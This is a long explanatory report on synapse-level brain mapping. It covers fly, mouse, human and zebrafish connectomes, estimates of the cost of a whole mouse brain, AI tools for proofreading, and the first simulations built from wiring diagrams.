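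Bates and colleagues conclude that control of behaviour is spread across many local circuits, with the brain areas for learning and navigation acting as supervisors. If so, a simulated fly brain without a body would lack much of the normal control system. But the influence score essentially measures distance through the network and ignores whether a connection excites or inhibits. A brain area with a low score could still be important, because a weak signal might determine which loop is active. Bates and colleagues write that the scores are "no substitute for experiments". Rachel Wilson, who helped lead the project, calls the large effect of the learning and navigation areas on behaviour "kind of a mystery" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

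### How male and female wiring differs

Male and female flies often respond differently to the same sight, sound or smell. Berg and colleagues compared the male map with the two female brain maps to look for the cause in the wiring. They found 7,205 cell types with the same form in both sexes, 114 that differ in shape, 262 that only males have and 69 that only females have. Types that differ between the sexes make up 4.8% of neurons in the male's central brain and 2.4% in the female's. They also affect other neurons through their connections. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), 12% of neurons in the male brain and 4% in the female brain show differences in wiring.

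Most of these differences are deep in the brain, while the sensory and motor neurons are largely the same. For instance, one kind of neuron that responds to courtship song has the same shape in both sexes. In females, it excites cells that open the vaginal plate and allow mating. Males lack those cells, and in males the neuron instead connects to one of the P1 neurons, a male-only group that promotes courtship and aggression, so a similar signal can lead to different behaviour.

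Earlier experiments indicated that vPN1, another song-responsive neuron in males, excites P1 neurons, but the map's transmitter predictions strongly suggest that vPN1 is inhibitory. Berg and colleagues found that vPN1 connects to a neuron that inhibits P1. By inhibiting that neuron, vPN1 could release P1 from inhibition, which would look like excitation in an experiment.

Before these maps, researchers looked for sex differences almost entirely among neurons that use two genes, *fruitless* and *doublesex*, which control sexual development. In the central brain, 89% of the male-only neurons do appear to use at least one of these genes. But searching the whole brain revealed more differences, and Berg and colleagues could not match 188 of the sex-specific or differently shaped types to any earlier description.

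All these comparisons rest on one male and two females, one of them only partly mapped, so a difference in how the maps were made can be mistaken for a sex difference. Berg and colleagues found a likely example in the first stages of the smell system. The male's wiring differed from that of FlyWire's female across the whole region but resembled that of the hemibrain's female. The difference very likely came from how FlyWire's makers had imaged and segmented the brain.

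## What have the reconstructions of mouse, human and fish brain tissue delivered?

Nobody has mapped a whole mammalian brain at the level of synapses, or even one complete area of a mammal's cortex, the brain's outer layer. The two best-known reconstructions each cover about a cubic millimetre of cortex, one from the visual areas of a mouse and the other from the temporal lobe of a woman with epilepsy. The mouse tissue is more useful for emulation because researchers recorded its neurons' activity before slicing it. For larval zebrafish, researchers now have a draft dataset that combines the wiring and activity of an entire brain.

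### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

In 1979, Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking neuroscientists for the impossible, such as "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" and the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) consortium attempted roughly this in a single male mouse. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the result.

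At Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, the mouse stood or ran on a treadmill with its head held still and watched videos. Most were ten-second clips of films, sport and computer-generated scenes. Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* lists *The Matrix* and *Mad Max: Fury Road* among the films. Over 14 sessions, the team used calcium imaging to record an estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons in the primary visual cortex and three neighbouring visual areas. Each session covered only a few thin layers of tissue, or about 8,000 neurons on average, so the team never recorded all 75,909 at once.

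The Allen Institute then cut the tissue into 27,972 slices over 12 days, with people watching in shifts around the clock to stop the machine if it began to lose slices. Five electron microscopes imaged the slices over about six months, and a team at Princeton aligned and segmented the images. The volume contains more than 200,000 cells, many of them not neurons, and software detected 524 million synapses. In small samples checked by hand, the software had caught 89% of the real synapses, and 96% of its detections were correct.

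The team also had to find the same neurons in both the recordings and the electron microscope images. Experts matched 15,439 neurons by hand, using blood vessels and cell bodies as landmarks. Software has matched about twice as many, though its matches differ from the experts' in roughly one case in ten.

Most of the map has not been proofread. The software traced dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's input, well, but it often failed to follow axons, which are thinner. By September 2024, people and programs had made more than a million edits, but only 1,433 of the 84,035 neurons that the team had separated from one another had proofread axons. Some of those axons are incomplete. An axon typically needs 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 a week. At that pace, finishing all the axons would take between 300 and 4,000 person-years, compared with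 about 33 for FlyWire's map of a whole fly brain.

Princeton announced that Crick's wiring diagram "is complete", but Bae and colleagues call their work "a first draft". They would consider Crick's challenge met once the axon reconstructions are finished and someone has recorded most of the cells precisely enough to detect single spikes.

### Similar neurons tend to connect

Earlier studies found that neurons in mouse visual cortex are more likely to connect if they respond to similar things. Most covered small patches, usually within one layer of the primary visual cortex. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) used recordings and a wiring map of the same tissue to test whether the pattern also holds between layers and between visual areas.

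Ding and colleagues started with 148 neurons whose axons people had proofread, and found 4,811 recorded neurons that receive synapses from them. For each connected pair, they calculated how closely the two neurons' responses to the same videos matched. Connected neurons might match closely only because neurons that respond alike lie in the same place and so have more chances to connect. The researchers therefore compared the real partners both with neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of the axon but received no synapse from it, and with neurons in the same region that the axon never came near.

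The neurons that the first neuron connected to responded most like it, those its axon passed without connecting were less similar, and the distant neurons were the least similar. An axon therefore tends to run close to neurons that respond like its own cell, and to connect with the most similar of those it passes. This held within visual areas and between them, in both directions. The finding required both the recordings, to show which neurons responded alike, and the map, to show which ones had the chance to connect and didn't.

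Ding and colleagues also separated what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Axons tended to run near neurons that matched their own on either measure. But when an axon and a dendrite were close, only a match in what their neurons responded to made a synapse more likely.

The pattern is real but weak. Similar pairs also had larger synapses, but the correlation was only 0.032, so similarity accounts for about a tenth of one per cent of the variation in size. A modeller could not use it to predict how strong a particular connection is. The effect on whether neurons connect may be somewhat larger than measured, because some axons were not fully reconstructed and some real partners were therefore placed in the comparison groups.

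The location of the sample also affected one result. Neurons in the primary visual cortex often respond most strongly to edges at a certain angle, called their preferred angle. Earlier studies had found that neurons in the upper layers tend to connect if their preferred angles are similar. Ding and colleagues could not reproduce this when they looked at preferred angle alone. Pairs of neurons had similar preferred angles whether or not they were connected, probably because most neurons in that spot do.

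The result also affects how researchers could copy a mammal's brain. Flies are similar enough that researchers can record neural activity in one and use the wiring diagram of another, but a single cell type in mouse cortex contains a huge number of neurons that respond to different things. Bae and colleagues conclude that wiring rules based only on cell type won't be enough, so researchers need to record and map the *same* mouse.

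### Is the "digital twin" a copy of the mouse's visual cortex?

The MICrONS mouse saw only six clips repeatedly in each session, which is little data for comparing thousands of neurons. Ding and colleagues therefore estimated most of the responses with a "digital twin", an artificial neural network that predicts how each recorded neuron would respond to any video, and ran it on 250 new clips. In tests on other mice, the twin's estimates of how similarly neurons respond were more accurate than direct measurements from six clips. The main results also held with the MICrONS mouse's measured responses.

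*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) explains how the twin works. One part uses eye tracking to work out what the mouse could see on the screen. Another takes in the mouse's running speed and pupil size, which are rough indicators of how alert it was. The largest part, called the core, turns the video into a set of visual features. The last part predicts each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of the features at one point in the visual field, using weights learned for that neuron.

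Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight other mice. They then kept it fixed and trained only the smaller parts on the MICrONS mouse, using an average of 42 minutes of data from each session. This worked better than training a whole new network on each session, presumably because the core had already learned much of what mice share in how they process images.

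For the typical neuron, the correlation between predicted and recorded activity was 0.58 to 0.76, depending on the session, on a scale where 1 is the best that noise in the recordings allows. Squaring these numbers suggests that the twin captures between a third and three-fifths of the variation that a perfect model could predict. In other mice, models with the same core also predicted responses to moving dots and patterned noise, although they had trained only on ordinary video. For neurons that strongly preferred edges at one angle, the models usually predicted that angle to within a few degrees.

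Despite its name, the twin is not an emulation. Its training used no anatomical data, and its core is a general-purpose network that stands in for everything between the screen and the recorded neuron, including the eye. The simulated neurons don't connect to one another, so deleting one would leave the rest unchanged, whereas silencing a neuron in the mouse could affect every cell it connects to. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the twin approximates some of the system's outputs without reproducing the rule that generates them. It also covers only part of the visual system in a mouse passively watching a screen, and it takes the animal's running as an input rather than predicting it.

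The twin contains some information about anatomy. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of 11 types a neuron belonged to from the weights the twin had learned for it. The classifier was right 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. This suggests that a neuron's activity offers clues to its structure, but predicting its type is much easier than recovering the wiring.

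### A fragment of human cortex

The human tissue came from a 45-year-old woman whose surgeons had to remove a piece of her temporal lobe to reach the source of her epilepsy, deeper in the brain. A laboratory at Harvard quickly preserved the tissue and cut it into 5,019 slices, and a team at Google reconstructed the cells. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes a slab about 3 millimetres across but only 0.17 millimetres thick. *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* (Jain, 2024) compares its size to half a grain of rice. Imaging the slab took 326 days and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, or 1.4 million gigabytes.

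The slab contains about 57,000 cells, including 16,000 neurons, and about 150 million synapses. Glia, the brain's supporting cells, outnumber neurons two to one.

The most interesting finding is that an axon very occasionally forms many synapses with the same cell, in a few cases about 50. When an axon connects to another cell, it forms only one synapse 96.5% of the time. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found more of these strong, many-synapse connections than chance would explain, so they probably have some function. Jain speculates that they might allow very fast responses or store important memories, but nobody has tested either idea.

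The team also found an unfamiliar group of neurons in the deepest layers of the cortex. Each has one especially large dendrite near its base, and most of these dendrites lean in one of two mirror-image directions. Neurons whose dendrites lean the same way tend to be next to each other. Elsewhere, some axons were coiled into knots. Nobody knows the function of these neurons or the knots, and the knots could be an effect of the woman's epilepsy or her medication. The tissue looked normal under a light microscope, but only samples from other people could show whether epilepsy or medication caused the knots.

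The human map is even less finished than the mouse one. Shapson-Coe and colleagues proofread 104 neurons, each of which needed about 760 corrections. At that rate, all 16,000 neurons would need about 12 million. The software missed 35% of inhibitory synapses but only 11% of excitatory ones, so a model built directly from these counts would have too little inhibition. Nobody recorded the neurons' activity either, so the model's activity couldn't be compared with that of the real tissue. The data and proofreading tools are online, and anyone can apply to help correct the rest.

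### Why a cubic millimetre is a poor sample

Princeton estimates that the MICrONS volume contains about a thousandth of a mouse's connectome. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) puts the human fragment at about a millionth of a human brain. The number of connections that cross the edges of these volumes matters more than their small size.

Neurons in the cortex send axons to other areas, the opposite side of the brain and regions far below, and their inputs come from equally far away. Signals from a mouse's eye, for example, reach the visual cortex through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. In the MICrONS volume, axons from the thalamus appear only as fragments that enter from outside, with no cell body to show where they came from. McGovern Institute's *All the connections* (2026) notes that the volume mostly shows parts of cells. Anyone simulating this piece of cortex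 would have to invent much of its input.

Some of the longest axons belong to neurons that release neuromodulators. The Allen Institute's *out of the blue – and into the rest of the brain* describes the longest brain cell measured so far in a mouse. Researchers found it while studying the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of neurons in the brainstem that supplies much of the brain with noradrenaline, a chemical involved in alertness. A reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of cortex may include part of such an axon, but it won't show which cells control the neuron.

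A sample of cortex also leaves out the deep regions that make an animal hungry, frightened or sleepy, and most of the circuits that signal reward. These regions and circuits are mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and they are the parts of the brain that matter most for proposals to base an AI's motivations on the brain's. Other large samples leave them out too. Bae and colleagues found only three other public rodent reconstructions from the previous ten years that were at least 5% as large as theirs, two from other parts of the cortex and one from the visual part of the thalamus.

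A small sample can still show how a circuit works if the whole circuit fits inside it, though circuits in mammalian cortex are rarely so self-contained. Bae and colleagues single out a study in which researchers recorded activity in a tiny part of a zebrafish's smell system, then traced almost all of its 1,003 neurons by hand. The researchers used the 18,483 connections to explain how the circuit makes responses to different smells easier to tell apart. In September 2026, a team led from Columbia University published a map of part of the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish. Januszewski and Jain, whose group at Google helped make the map, call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate brain.

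The next mouse map should be larger. In 2024, Jain announced that Google was working with Harvard, Princeton and others to map the mouse's hippocampus, which is important for memory. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain still listed "mapping a portion of the mouse brain" among the projects their methods would help advance. The hippocampus would be a new kind of tissue to map at this scale, but the map would still lack the deep regions that drive behaviour.

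Jain and Lichtman write that many laboratories are looking for a way to map an entire mouse brain. Sven Dorkenwald, who helped lead FlyWire and worked on MICrONS, told the McGovern Institute that he thinks this can be done within 10 to 15 years. That depends on automating proofreading, since even a large community of volunteers and paid staff would be too slow. He plans to train AI on the millions of corrections people have already made.

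### A whole fish brain

A zebrafish larva is a vertebrate, with a hypothalamus and a brainstem, and its brain is about the size of an adult fly's. The larva is also transparent, so researchers can record activity in nearly all of its brain with a light microscope while it is alive.

Researchers have had electron microscope images of the whole larval zebrafish brain for years, but turning such images into a wiring diagram has taken much longer. *Whole-brain serial-section electron microscopy in larval zebrafish* (Hildebrand, Cicconet and colleagues, 2017) presented one set of images. *Automated synapse-level reconstruction of neural circuits in the larval zebrafish brain* (2022) added the first openly available set detailed enough to show synapses.

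A newer dataset, Fish1, comes from a seven-day-old fish. Harvard University, which released it with Google, counts 187,053 cell bodies in the brain, spinal cord and nearby clusters of neurons. Before slicing the fish, the team used fluorescent labels to mark about 41,000 of its excitatory and inhibitory neurons. For those cells, modellers can use the labels instead of the predicted transmitters they rely on in the fly. But Google Research describes Fish1 as "not a comprehensive brain map". It contains several complete circuits, and researchers who need others have to proofread them.

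Fish1 has no recordings of activity. The Lichtman, Engert, Del Bene and Bahl laboratories have since released Fish1.5, which combines recordings and electron microscopy from another seven-day-old fish, though the recordings cover only part of the brain.

The most ambitious project is Fish Fire&Wire, a collaboration between Janelia, Harvard and Google. The team recorded activity across the brain of a six-day-old fish during a range of behaviours, then sliced and imaged the same animal. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* reports a total of about 140,000 neurons, and the team has aligned the recordings with the wiring cell by cell. The images also include sense organs and the connections to muscles, so researchers should be able to follow a signal from sensation to movement. Recordings like these can also benchmark models that predict a fish's brain activity.

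Google Research calls this the first complete connectome of a vertebrate, but in late 2026 "complete" seems premature. Janelia writes that the work is "not yet complete" and that proofreaders are still partway through about 35 person-years of corrections. In September, Januszewski and Jain also called the released version preliminary and said a fully proofread one was coming. Laboratories can already request the current draft but must agree not to submit papers based on it before December 2027.

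## What does a connectome cost, and what would a whole mouse brain cost?

Every price for a map of a whole mouse brain is a projection. Published estimates range from about $10 million to more than $20 billion. Most of the difference comes from differing estimates of the human labour needed to correct the errors software makes when it traces neurons.

### The falling cost of a neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, which was traced by hand, cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent larval zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. Total costs haven't fallen, because researchers have moved on to bigger brains. The worm connectome, with roughly 300 neurons, cost about $5 million, while Schons reports that the work to record and map a zebrafish brain has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

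The cost of the adult fly connectome is harder to estimate. Balwit's *Barcoding Brains* puts it at over $40 million, or about $290 per neuron, and attributes about 95% of that to proofreading. But FlyWire's 33 person-years of proofreading would cost perhaps $3 million at ordinary salaries. The $40 million probably includes more than a decade of other work, in which case proofreading's share was much smaller than 95%. Any cost per neuron depends heavily on what it includes.

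It also depends on how much wiring each neuron has. Balwit quotes an estimate that a mouse brain has over 10,000 times as much wiring as a fly's. It has only about 500 times as many neurons, so the average mouse neuron has at least 20 times as much wiring. Comparisons by volume vary more. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives the mouse brain 28,571 times the volume of the fly's. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, gives about 6,500 times, presumably because the two papers define the fly's brain differently.

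FlyWire's figures work out to 28 minutes of proofreading per neuron. For a pyramidal cell in mouse cortex, one of the hardest types, Zanichelli and colleagues report an estimate of about 40 hours, which covers only the part of the axon near the cell body. At $10 an hour, the rate they assume for outsourced proofreaders, proofreading one such neuron costs $400. A laboratory that pays a company to do it might spend $500 to $1,000 per neuron.

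### Twenty microscopes for four years

Imaging is the easiest part to estimate. To follow the thinnest axons, researchers usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across. At 10 nanometres, a millimetre is 100,000 voxels long, so a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels.

The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts. Zanichelli and colleagues put the average at 100 to 200 million voxels a second after accounting for downtime and sample changes. At 200 million, one microscope would take 2.5 billion seconds, or about 79 years, to image a mouse brain. Twenty microscopes could finish in about four years.

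The imaging time depends heavily on speed and voxel size. At 100 million voxels a second, the same 20 machines would need eight years. Using 20-nanometre voxels at the original speed would cut the number of voxels to an eighth and the imaging time to about 10 microscope-years, but the thinnest axons would be harder to follow.

Actual projects have been much slower. At the pace of the MICrONS team, which used a different kind of microscope, imaging a whole mouse brain would take about 1,250 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest elsewhere in their report that a five-year scan would need 40 to 50 of the 91-beam machines, at least twice as many as the simple calculation implies.

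An advanced electron microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again. At $5 million each, 20 microscopes would cost about $200 million to buy and maintain. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running one of these machines costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, and at that rate 79 microscope-years would cost between $0.7 billion and $3.5 billion. A facility that ran its own microscopes around the clock should pay less than that, but the gap between the two totals shows that even the price of imaging is uncertain.

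### What Wellcome expected in 2023

The usual reference for these costs is *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from Wellcome, a British foundation that funds health research. Schons and Payne both give its estimates, and Payne breaks them down into three stages.

| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging, with 20 electron microscopes | 5 years | $200–300 million |
| Aligning and segmenting the images | 2 years | About $800 million |
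| Proofreading | 7–15 years | $7–21 billion |

Proofreading comes to $100 to $300 for each of the brain's 70 million neurons. It makes up 86% to 95% of the total cost, so Payne slightly overstates its share by putting it above 95%. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same report for a much lower proofreading cost, "upwards of $1 billion".

Wellcome estimates the labour at about 100,000 person-years. If a person-year is 2,000 hours, that is just under three hours per neuron, at $35 to $105 an hour. By contrast, Zanichelli and colleagues give 40 hours at $10 an hour for a pyramidal cell. At those figures, the labour for every neuron in a mouse brain would cost $28 billion. Most neurons should take less time, because pyramidal cells have unusually large and fine axons, but nobody has proofread enough of a mouse brain to know the average.

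In this estimate, computing costs more than imaging, and storage could add to the cost. A mouse brain would produce between 500 petabytes and one exabyte (1,000 petabytes) of raw images, depending on whether each voxel uses one byte or two. Payne writes that storing this much data in the cloud would cost over $1 billion. That expense looks avoidable, because Zanichelli and colleagues describe a compression method that makes electron microscope images up to 128 times smaller without harming the later tracing. At that ratio, an exabyte would shrink to about 8 petabytes.

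### Software that leaves fewer errors

If proofreading is most of the cost, giving proofreaders fewer errors to fix could save money. Google's PATHFINDER, described in 2025, first divides the images into fragments of neurons and identifies which fragments might belong together. Another network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, then rejects combinations whose shape doesn't resemble a real neuron. People do something similar when they zoom out from a confusing spot to see whether the whole cell looks right.

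Google tested PATHFINDER on all the axons in a block of mouse cortex. It made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method. From this, Google calculated that people could proofread a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster than previously estimated.

Schons gives the new speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour of human work. At that speed, a whole mouse brain of 500 billion cubic micrometres would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years. That is roughly 500 times as fast as the 2019 reconstruction of a small block of mouse cortex, which took 4,000 hours for about half a million cubic micrometres, or roughly 120 an hour.

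But the factor of 84 depends on the baseline speed. Dividing PATHFINDER's 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour by 84 gives 800. At that speed, proofreading a mouse brain would take over 300,000 person-years, about three times Wellcome's figure of 100,000. PATHFINDER would be about 27 times faster than Wellcome's figure implies, so dividing Wellcome's cost by 84 mixes two baselines.

Google has since improved PATHFINDER slightly by training it partly on artificial pieces of neurons. In *MoGen*, Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model to turn a random cloud of points into the shape of a piece of neuron. Its training data included 1,795 axons that people had verified, and experts couldn't tell the artificial pieces from real ones. Millions of these shapes then made up 10% of PATHFINDER's training data. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski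 and Rieger, 2026) reports that this reduced errors in mouse axons by 4.4%, mainly because the software merged fewer separate cells. It estimates that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If 157 is 4.4% of the total, Google expects proofreading to take about 3,600 person-years, which is close to the estimate from Schons's figure.

Software can also help after segmentation, by learning from corrections people have already made. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) tried this at Janelia on the map of the male fly and found that a trained model could deliver 90% of the value of one proofreading procedure at 80% lower cost. Fly neurons are easier to proofread than mouse neurons, though, and this procedure was only part of the proofreading.

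Better images can also lower the cost of proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreaders working on newer images of mouse hippocampus finished one kind of axon five times as efficiently as in the MICrONS data. The same gain in cortex would cut the cost of proofreading a pyramidal cell's axon from $400 to about $80.

### Can general AI models proofread?

PATHFINDER and Autoproof are specialised systems. A general AI model that could make a proofreader's decisions from images would be more convenient, since a laboratory could use it on a new species without first collecting thousands of corrections. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models such as Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 could identify pieces of neuron, repair wrongly split neurons and spot wrongly merged ones in fly and mouse data. The best models were promising but still worse than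 experts.

That test showed the models pictures of reconstructed shapes rather than the original microscope images. A larger successor, *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026), includes both. The team collected 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly datasets, and trained a single vision network on them.

*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then tested newer general models on the microscope images from this collection. In one task, the models saw two neighbouring pieces and had to decide whether they belonged to the same neuron. Random guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 73% on mouse images and 65% on fly images, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67% and 63%. Four worked examples raised the best scores to 76% and 74%. The models did worse at spotting merged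 neurons, where neither reached 70% even with examples.

Further training helped much more. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three medium-sized open models on about 530,000 of the experts' decisions. All three then scored about 94% or 95% on split neurons and 90% or 91% on merged ones, level with the specialised network. When the team trained models only on mouse and fly images and tested them on human and zebrafish tissue, the best fine-tuned model found merged neurons better than the specialised networks did. In zebrafish, it scored 83%, against 75% for the best specialised network. Accuracy on new species may be the main advantage of general models, because the small specialised networks are cheaper to run and about as accurate on species they were trained on.

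Even a model with 95% accuracy would make several mistakes on every axon, because mouse axons typically need hundreds of edits each. One wrong merge can attach a neuron to connections that belong to another cell. The benchmark is also easier than real proofreading because it gives the model the location to check, which a proofreader has to find.

AI has therefore changed proofreading a great deal by 2026, but mainly through networks built for the purpose. In September, Li and colleagues reported that general models could not yet replace a proofreader without further training. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so those results may already be out of date. People still do the final checks, which Januszewski and Rieger describe as the most time-consuming step.

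### Replacing the electron microscope

Several groups want to avoid electron microscopes. In expansion microscopy, researchers embed brain tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies and add water. The gel swells evenly and stretches the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show details that were previously too small to see. Researchers can also attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins, so a map could include some of the chemistry that electron microscopy misses.

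LICONN, a version of this method published in 2025, was the first convincing demonstration that light microscopy could be used for dense tracing of neurons. The team expanded pieces of mouse brain about 16-fold in each direction, giving a resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 nanometres in depth. Software and human proofreaders then traced the neurons about as accurately as in electron microscope images. The labels distinguished excitatory from inhibitory synapses and revealed some electrical junctions between cells.

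The LICONN team imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years for a mouse brain, compared with 79 for a 91-beam electron microscope. But LICONN used a standard light microscope, and a laboratory could buy many of those for the price of one electron microscope. The laboratory would also have to handle about two litres of gel, because expanding a half-millilitre mouse brain sixteen-fold in every direction increases its volume about 4,000 times.

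Zanichelli and colleagues describe a faster light microscope, ExA-SPIM, that costs about $175,000 to $250,000 and imaged whole mouse brains in 24 hours per colour. The brains were expanded only threefold, and the images were much too coarse to trace every neuron. Researchers hope to combine this speed with LICONN's resolution, but nobody has yet done so on a whole brain.

**Barcodes.** E11 Bio, a nonprofit laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area that Payne founded, uses expansion microscopy to reduce the need for proofreading. In its PRISM method, viruses carry the genes for 18 marker proteins into the brain. Each neuron produces a random selection of these proteins, which acts as a barcode. Researchers stain the tissue repeatedly to reveal different sets of markers, and software uses the resulting colours to match pieces of the same neuron. If the software loses an axon at a damaged spot,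 it can look for the same barcode on the other side.

In a test on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than a single colour did, and let the software match fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. That improvement would be a large saving, but it was measured against single-colour light-microscope images, so it can't simply be added to PATHFINDER's improvement on electron microscope images.

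A whole mouse brain is about 50,000 times larger than the test sample. Eighteen proteins allow 262,144 barcodes, so with 70 million neurons, an average of at least 267 would share each one. This may not matter much, since software only has to distinguish fibres that pass close to each other. Getting the barcodes into the neurons is a more serious problem. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one virus designed to reach the brain through the bloodstream enters only 5% to 20% of brain cells, and the method doesn't help with neurons that have no barcode.

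**Sequencing.** Other methods, including Connectome-seq, use RNA barcodes read by DNA sequencing machines. In principle, this could let researchers map neurons by sequencing, which is already cheap. The approach works well for finding which regions a neuron sends its axon to, with more than 100,000 neurons per experiment. Finding individual connections is harder because the barcodes have to reach the synapses and remain readable there. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, detailed connection mapping is at the scale of hundreds of neurons.

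**X-rays.** X-rays pass through much thicker tissue than electrons do, so researchers could make fewer cuts and lose less material. X-rays also leave the sample available for other kinds of imaging. One consortium has reached a cubic millimetre a minute, fast enough to scan a mouse brain in about eight hours, but at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is too coarse for synapses. Another group has resolved single synapses with X-rays, but too slowly for large volumes. Both approaches need a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that many other scientists also want to use.

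### The mouse calculation with new figures

At PATHFINDER's speed, proofreading would take 7.4 million hours. That would cost about $74 million at $10 an hour, or about $780 million at $105 an hour, the top of the range that Wellcome's figures imply. The cost per neuron would be roughly $1 to $11, compared with Wellcome's estimate of $100 to $300.

Payne also estimates that expansion microscopy could match electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost, and that more efficient software could make segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper. The last column of the table includes these savings too.

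| Stage | Wellcome, 2023 | With PATHFINDER | With Payne's savings too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $200–300 million | $20–30 million |
| Aligning and segmenting | $800 million | $800 million | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $74–780 million | $74–780 million |
| **Total** | **$8–22 billion** | **$1.1–1.9 billion** | **$0.1–0.9 billion** |

The middle column is easier to defend because it changes only the stage where someone has measured a large improvement. Computing becomes the biggest expense in most of that column's range, and Wellcome's $800 million may well be too high now, so a total somewhat below $1 billion seems possible with electron microscopes.

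The most important assumption is that PATHFINDER would work as well in the rest of the brain as it did in one block of cortex. Many axons cross several millimetres of brain, and each millimetre spans 50,000 images at a spacing of 20 nanometres. An error anywhere along an axon cuts off everything beyond it. If proofreaders worked at a tenth of the expected speed, proofreading would cost $0.7 billion to $7.8 billion and again be the largest part of the budget.

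PATHFINDER's test images were also of high quality. They came from an ion-beam method, like the hemibrain's, which avoids many of the gaps and distortions that cause errors in tracing software. The calculation assumes that 20 microscopes could produce equally good images at full speed for four years, and that people would accept the number of errors left at the end. FlyWire's proofreaders left many fine twigs unattached, and a mouse map meant for emulation would probably have to be more complete.

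Payne's savings are less certain. The last column reaches $100 million only if every assumption is as favourable as possible, including proofreaders at $10 an hour and PATHFINDER-like accuracy on images from a light microscope. Yet $100 million is E11 Bio's target for the first mouse connectome, and Payne predicted in December 2024 that it could be ready within five years. He planned to increase the volume and the number of barcodes about tenfold every year. Starting from a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, that pace would reach a whole mouse brain in just under five years, so a slow year would push it past his prediction.

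Schons is a little more cautious. He describes a path to a mouse connectome for $100 million, but later in the essay he puts the first one in the low hundreds of millions and each further one in the tens of millions. Payne suggests that later brains might cost as little as $10 million. These lower prices leave out the cost of developing the methods and buying the microscopes. They also depend on software doing almost all the proofreading, because the remaining human work would cost $74 million per brain even at $10 an hour.

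Januszewski and Rieger, who develop PATHFINDER, sound less optimistic than those who cite it. In April 2026, they wrote that reconstructing the entire brain of a mammal "remains far out of reach".

Budgets for current projects give another indication of the cost. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched a $150 million programme to develop methods for mapping whole brains. Harvard and Google's hippocampus project, which the programme funded, had $33 million to image and proofread 10 cubic millimetres. At the same rate, a whole mouse brain would cost $1.65 billion. That is well below Wellcome's estimate, and it includes some one-off spending on developing methods. However, the project covers only 2% of a mouse brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, changes in NIH funding also seem to have disrupted it in early 2025, though the technical work appears to have continued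 without that funding.

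## How much can be predicted from a wiring diagram alone?

Whether a mouse connectome is worth a billion dollars depends partly on how much of a brain's activity researchers could predict from it. The fruit fly is the best animal for testing this, because its connectome is nearly complete and researchers can check predictions by switching neurons on and off with light. The models in this section have no bodies, and a modeller stimulates some of the simulated neurons to see which others respond.

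### A whole fly brain with one fitted number

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne et al., 2024) describes the simulation that also helped explain how a walking fly stops. It contains 127,400 neurons from an early version of FlyWire's map and models them all as identical leaky integrate-and-fire neurons.

Two quantities describe each neuron. One is *u*, its voltage above the resting level. The other is *g*, the drive from its recent input, which is the voltage that *u* moves towards. They change as follows:

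- *du/dt = (g − u) / 20 ms*
- *dg/dt = −g / 5 ms*

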